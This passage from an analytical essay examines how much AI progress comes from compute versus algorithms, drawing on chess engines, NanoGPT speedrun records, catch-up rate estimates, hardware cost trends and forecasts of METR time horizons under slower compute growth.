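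The Deep Blue team's engineering estimate of 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed provides another check on the chess regression, which gives 242 without a time trend. We would expect the regression's figure to be higher if it credits compute with some of the gains from better programs. Of the 37.6 points that chess programs gained each year, the lower estimate leaves much more to be explained by factors other than compute, nearly 10 points instead of fewer than 4.

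Hippke's result suggests that even 10 points a year may be too low for recent decades. At 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, two orders of magnitude are worth 400 points. If programs made that gain in the two decades or so after Deep Blue, they improved by nearly 20 points a year. This estimate is rough because the value of extra speed varies. In matches between copies of one modern program, doubling the number of positions it could examine added 237 points at 8,000 positions but only 79 at two million.

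For language models, the equivalent experiment would train old and new designs with both old and new amounts of compute. Training a new design with little compute is cheap, but training an old one, such as an LSTM, with the compute of a frontier model would cost as much as the frontier model, and no company has much reason to pay for that. Gundlach and colleagues therefore had to estimate how such an LSTM would perform by extrapolating from small ones.

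### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition that fixes both the hardware and the target. Contributors train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2, about 124 million parameters, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They try to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as quickly as possible. They may change almost anything except the stream of training text, and must submit enough runs to show that they didn't hit the target by luck.

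The table gives selected records. The early ones come from the project's own list, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes*. The October 2025 time is from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and the last is from an analysis by METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems.

| Date | Minutes | Changes that led to this record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Starting point, Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 |
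| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding |
| October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new training algorithm |
| October 2024 | 15.2 | Improvements to Muon, a new activation function, extra normalization, different starting weights |
| November 2024 | 8.2 | Faster software, connections that skip layers, a cap on output scores |
| November 2024 | 5.0 | More skip connections, FlexAttention with a much longer context |
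| January 2025 | 3.0 | Extra embeddings, sliding attention windows, lower numerical precision in the last layer |
| October 2025 | 2.3 | Many smaller changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | Further changes, including new forms of attention and word-pair embedding |

The record has since fallen further. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* gives the best human time as 79.7 seconds and reports the company Recursive's claim that its AI system reached 77.5 seconds, about 35 times faster than the starting point.

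Each record includes all the earlier changes that its contributors kept, so the drop in time does not show what a new change would achieve on its own. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining*, which applies the same idea to a different kind of model, describes its records as "chronological records, not controlled comparisons". Its developers ran a separate matched experiment to test which changes mattered. NanoGPT contributors publish their code, so others can run matched experiments on their changes too. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) already gives AI agents the code from one record and tests whether they can reproduce the next improvement, for 19 records.

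The competition measures time, which can fall without any reduction in compute. Upgrading PyTorch alone cut the record from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. Still, most of the gain seems to come from using less compute. By early 2025 contributors had cut the time 15-fold, while training text had fallen almost 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, for a model of about the same size. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, which shares an author with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimates that changes other than reducing the number of operations account for a factor of only about 1.1 in the speedup between 2024 and 2026.

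The speedup is harder to convert into a yearly rate. METR's figure of 31-fold in 22 months equals 6.5-fold a year, but the starting design resembled one from 2019, and contributors spent the early months adding techniques that other researchers already had. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas imported unchanged, 3.0 to ideas adapted from earlier work and only 1.6 to ideas invented for the speedrun. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 and gets 1.6-fold a year. The speedrun's rules hold the training text fixed, and adding a rough allowance for better text raises the rate to about 2.2-fold.

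A separate track isolates one component by letting contributors change only the training algorithm, its schedules, the starting weights and some settings. They count training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 in May 2026, after about 10,000 runs. Prime Intellect reports that the human record was 2,600 steps by August, 21% below the baseline of 3,290.

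Some of the speedrun's improvements have worked in much larger models. METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon. In a post quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), Karpathy explains that he took many improvements from the project for nanochat. The project's organisers accept that other changes, such as the cap on output scores, probably won't scale.

They also tested the October 2024 version at 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on the HellaSwag test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline, a 2.5-fold reduction in cost. On the small model, the same version was about 3.5 times faster than the baseline. Roughly 70% of the gain, measured on a log scale, therefore remained after a twelvefold increase in model size, although the two tests measure different things.

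A frontier model is far larger still, and the competition is poorly suited to finding gains that depend on scale, because contributors keep only changes that help a small model and the baseline was already a transformer. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that none of the record-setting changes clearly becomes more valuable with scale.

### What an instrument for compute would need

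Nobody randomly assigns compute to frontier developers, so researchers would need an instrument, which is something that changes how much compute developers use, is unrelated to how good their algorithms already were, and affects performance only through compute. The compute coefficient is then the difference in performance between affected and unaffected developers, divided by their difference in log compute.

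Suppose a late shipment of chips halves the compute of some training runs and does not affect the others. Halving compute lowers its base-10 logarithm by 0.3. If the affected models score 0.3 log-odds lower, then b = 0.3/0.3 = 1. This estimate is valid even if the best developers normally use the most compute, provided the delay affects good and bad developers alike.

If the affected teams respond by improving their algorithms and win back 0.1 log-odds, the difference shrinks to 0.2 and the estimate of b falls to 0.67. For the laboratory that gains 1.0 log-odds a year, this error would raise the estimated rate of algorithmic progress from 2.5-fold to 8-fold.

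A late chip delivery is a better candidate for a natural experiment than export controls, but only if the team trains on schedule with the chips it has. If the team waits for the rest, it will train with the compute it planned and release the model later. Suppliers might also serve their largest customers first, so delays would correlate with a developer's size and perhaps its skill. And companies have little reason to publish the details, so the sample would probably be small.

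Export controls would probably lead developers to improve their algorithms, as in the example. Researchers would also be comparing developers in different countries, so any other difference that arose between those countries at the same time would bias the estimate. The controls may be more useful for studying how a shortage of compute affects the search for better algorithms.

The launch of a faster chip fails to isolate the effect of compute for a different reason. If every developer can buy the chip at about the same time, the launch raises compute for the whole field, and its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the year.

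Thompson, Ge and Manso acknowledge that they had no instrument or natural experiment. Whitfill proposes instruments in his note but does not try any.

A public computing centre with too many applicants could create an instrument for compute by awarding time on its machines by lottery. If the centre required winners to spend the extra time on a larger run of a design they had already submitted, the lottery would identify the direct effect of compute. If winners could also use the time for experiments, the estimate would include the effect of some of the better algorithms they discovered. Either way, the result would apply to models of the size a public grant can pay for.

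## Dividing the credit, and forecasting a slowdown in compute

How much of AI's improvement came from compute depends on both b and how fast developers added compute, so even a perfect estimate of b from such a lottery would not be enough to calculate it. If m is the yearly growth in log compute, compute contributes b·m to performance each year and the time trend contributes g. In this section, compute means training compute unless the text specifies compute used for research or for running a model.

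### A small coefficient and a large share

In Thompson and colleagues' 2022 ImageNet regression, ten times more compute lowers the base-10 logarithm of the error rate by 0.065, and a year of better algorithms lowers it by 0.022. If a developer's compute grew tenfold a year, as it did for the largest systems between 2012 and 2019, compute would account for 0.065 of the 0.087 yearly drop, or 75% of the improvement, despite its small coefficient.

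Compute's share of the improvement is b·m/(b·m + g), which equals m/(m + g/b). The share is therefore more than half whenever compute grows by a larger factor each year than the factor by which algorithmic progress cuts the compute required for a given performance. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about 5-fold a year, so compute's share is half if required compute also falls about 5-fold a year. If required compute falls 3-fold a year, as several studies suggest, compute's share is 59%. If it falls 10-fold, Anson Ho's best guess in his review for Epoch AI, the share is 41%.

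### Chips, budgets and longer runs

Under either figure, better hardware accounts for only a small part of the progress. Epoch AI puts yearly growth at 3.5-fold for training cost and 49% for chip performance per dollar. Multiplied together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth.

Longer training runs account for part of the growth in cost, because Epoch AI spreads a cluster's cost over time and counts the part that falls within the training period. Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, so the value of the hardware in use at any one time must have grown by 3.5/1.4, or 2.5-fold, a year.

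| Source of progress | Yearly factor | Share of growth in compute | Share of progress, algorithms 3-fold | Share of progress, algorithms 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More money spent on hardware in use | 2.5 | 55% | 33% | 23% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 20% | 12% | 9% |
| More performance per dollar | 1.49 | 24% | 15% | 10% |
| Algorithmic progress | 3 or 10 | none | 40% | 58% |

So compute can explain most of the progress while better chips explain about a seventh of it.

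The split is approximate, partly because the growth rates cover different periods. The 49% applies only since 2023, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The measure also multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles, so the 49% excludes the gain from switching to lower precision. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can get about twice as many operations from the same chip. Growth in cost is also uncertain, and an older Epoch AI estimate of 2.4-fold a year would raise the chips' share of growth in compute from 24% to 31%.

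These sources of growth have different limits. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because chips and algorithms improve while a developer is committed to a long run. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from 5.2-fold to 3.7-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster.

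### How the frontier advanced, and how fast others caught up

In the basic regression, the frontier improves by b·m + g each year, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of 10^(g/b). Although both expressions contain the same g, measuring algorithmic progress at the frontier can in practice give a very different answer from measuring it by the fall in required compute, as Mertens and colleagues found when they compared the best model with the smallest adequate one.

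The fastest well-documented rates come from measuring progress at a fixed level of capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, is the source of the 16-fold median in Ho's review. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in December 2025. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The main analysis covers about 80 models from March 2023 to September 2025 whose compute Epoch AI considers known with reasonable confidence.

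Scher set thresholds at every five points on the index from 5 to 65. For each threshold, he picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope of the line is the catch-up rate at that threshold. The median across thresholds is a 16-fold fall in required compute each year. A subjectively weighted average, which favours thresholds with more data, gives a 57-fold fall, the "60×" in the title.

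One threshold accounts for much of the gap between the two figures. At a score of 45, required compute fell 30,000-fold a year. The trend line for that score starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with much less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. Leaving out this threshold lowers the weighted average to about 25-fold.

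Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the results depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both widely thought to have used a lot of compute relative to their performance. Scher reran the analysis without them and again got a median of 16-fold, with a weighted average of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still thought the figures were too high as estimates of catch-up progress, because later models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks, and because reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to answering. But he agreed that 3-fold was too low.

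The method is also sensitive to errors in the compute estimates. It selects the model with the least compute at each score, so an estimate that is much too low can set the trend, while one that is too high usually has no effect. Before Scher corrected a few entries, the analysis gave rates such as 200-fold. His overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

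A catch-up rate of 16-fold or more can be consistent with a much lower rate at the frontier. A company that wants to match an existing model can train on that model's outputs, copy published methods and skip approaches that failed. The company building the best model has no better model to learn from. In an early example from Ho's review for Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute to train. This kind of saving reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities without directly producing new ones.

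It would therefore be a mistake to put the catch-up rate into the formula for shares at the frontier. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ten times more compute adds 0.39 within a generation of LLaMA models. If frontier developers gained 57-fold a year from algorithms and 5-fold from compute, their models would improve by 0.39 × (1.76 + 0.70), or 0.96 a year. Ho and colleagues measured 0.55. The median rate of 16-fold is harder to rule out, because with the same growth in compute and the lower slope of 0.28 from the LLaMA 3.1 models, it would give 0.53.

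A newer model can also take less compute to train but cost more to use. Scher compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later. The newer model scored higher and took 11 times less compute to train. But it generates so much more text before answering that running the index on it cost roughly $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. Both costs are approximate because prices vary a lot between providers.

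Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, directly measured the cost of using models and found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. When they looked only at open models, to limit the effect of changing profit margins, and adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining decline, which they attributed to algorithms, was about 3-fold a year. This rate is for running models, so its similarity to the 3-fold estimates for training may be a coincidence.

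### Do algorithms now outpace scaling?

In the 2010s, added compute almost certainly contributed more than better algorithms to progress in the largest AI systems. Their compute grew about tenfold a year, while Hernandez and Brown's estimate of algorithmic progress was only 1.7-fold a year, which gives algorithms less than a fifth of the credit. Since then, growth in compute has slowed to fivefold a year and most estimates of algorithmic progress have risen. Many people claim that algorithms now contribute more than compute.

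Some recent evidence also supports the claim. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. However, some of that improvement came from using more compute for each answer.

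Ho's review for Epoch AI contains the best reply to the claim. He accepts that the compute needed for a given capability falls quickly, but doubts that a steady supply of new algorithms explains this. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10-fold a year it would be about a million times more efficient. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs are so similar. He thinks that better data explains much of the measured progress, and that much of the rest comes from a few innovations whose savings grow with compute. If so, part of the gain credited to algorithms comes from scaling and would stop growing if compute did.

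The claim is well supported for catching up but unproven for the frontier. Ho's 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold includes the break-even rate of 5-fold. Even if the claim is true of the past few years, that does not mean progress would continue at more than half its pace without more compute.

### Forecasts when compute slows

While compute keeps growing at its historical rate, a forecaster does not need to divide the credit correctly. Fit A (b = 1, g = 0.4) and fit B (b = 0.5, g = 0.7) both predict an improvement of 1.0 log-odds a year when compute grows by 0.6 a year on the log scale.

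The two fits disagree when growth in compute changes. If it halves to 0.3, so that compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, fit A predicts 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.70 a year and fit B predicts 0.15 + 0.7 = 0.85. If compute stops growing, only g remains, which is 0.4 under fit A and 0.7 under fit B. A gain of 3 log-odds, which used to take three years, would then take seven and a half years under fit A and a little over four under fit B.

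These forecasts assume that algorithms keep improving at the old rate, but a shortage of compute would probably also limit experiments. The table adds two cases in which growth in research compute slows in proportion to growth in training compute. Growth in research compute accounts for half of algorithmic progress in the first case and all of it in the second.

| Improvement per year, in log-odds | Compute growth stays at 0.6 | Falls to 0.3 | Stops |
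|---|---|---|---|
| Fit A, algorithms unaffected | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Fit B, algorithms unaffected | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Fit A, half of algorithmic progress depends on compute | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Fit B, half of algorithmic progress depends on compute | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Either fit, all of it depends on compute | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the last row, the division between b and g no longer matters because both contributions shrink by the same proportion. The fits disagree most when algorithms improve independently of compute. For someone who believes fit B, what drives algorithmic progress matters more than the value of b. If compute stops growing, a different assumption about what drives that progress could lower the forecast from 0.70 to zero, while switching to fit A would lower it only to 0.40.

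A slowdown of about this size is plausible. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. They can outgrow the supply by taking a larger share of it, but only briefly. If their compute grew 5-fold a year while the supply grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, going from a quarter to the whole in two years. Epoch AI warns that growth at the top developers would then depend much more directly on how fast the world makes chips. Slowing from 5-fold to 2.5-fold growth is a drop of 0.3 on the log scale, as in the middle column of the table.

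The slowdown in compute has not happened yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that spending on compute was growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI.

### Time horizons under a slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a forecast of the kind in the table's last row. It measures performance by METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human. At 50% reliability, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

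In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A·C, where C is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. Algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments. A positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to be steady, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, so A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate m, and b is the compute elasticity of the time horizon, then

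growth of time horizon = b·(1 + λ/β)·m.

Halving m therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, whatever the values of b, λ and β.

To turn this into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate, and that operations per dollar keep improving as they did from 2018 to 2025. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

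| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | about 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | about 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. The researchers call the scenario primarily illustrative, and the dates also depend on the seven-month doubling time, so the delays are more informative than the dates.

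The most important assumption is that experimental compute alone limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year as before, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The two results are close, but this version still gives compute a substantial role in research and, like Douglas and Verstyuk's equation, fixes the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at 1.

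The historical record cannot confirm the main assumption, because time horizon and compute would both have grown at steady rates, as they did, even if algorithms had improved steadily for reasons unrelated to compute. The paper's other estimates show how much the forecast depends on this assumption. The paper estimates a compute elasticity of 0.45, so ten times as much training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. It estimates algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. At those central values, algorithms account for nearly half of the growth in time horizon. If growth in compute halved and algorithms were unaffected, the time horizon would double about every 9 months, compared with every 14 months under the researchers' assumption.

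*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, takes a middle position. It forecasts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that developers will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. It also forecasts that AI systems will speed up AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume in their forecast that the compute elasticity stays constant. They tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which used nearly the same algorithms at several sizes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log time horizon within the families, or 95% after they adjusted for models trained on an inefficient ratio of text to parameters. The largest models still fell slightly below the line. When the researchers let the elasticity decline with compute,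 the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to a slight bend in the data for two families, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

### No reliable compute figures for the newest models

These regressions are hard to update with the best models of 2026 because the most important variable, training compute, is missing. As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 5-fold growth a year, the largest run would have reached around 3 × 10²⁷ by then. Informal guesses put some closed models of 2026 at a little over 10²⁷, but there seems to be no reliable public estimate for any of them.

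A researcher could leave these models out, but the sample would then consist mostly of open models, many of which are catching up with closed ones. The year coefficient would partly measure how fast they catch up. Missing models can also distort estimates of the catch-up rate. Scher points out that OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, including it would have made one of his steepest lines less steep.

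Filling in missing compute values from the trend would be worse. If a researcher assumes that every frontier model of 2026 used the compute that 5-fold growth predicts, log compute for those models is an exact function of the date. Data from those models can then help estimate the total, b·m + g, but not how to divide it between the two terms.

Better data exist for whole companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers use. These estimates cannot replace figures for individual models, because a company can increase its total compute while training its next model with less, as OpenAI very likely did with GPT-5. They are better suited to the model of Whitfill and colleagues, which uses a company's total compute for research and training. But they also include compute for serving customers, which a forecaster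 would have to subtract first.
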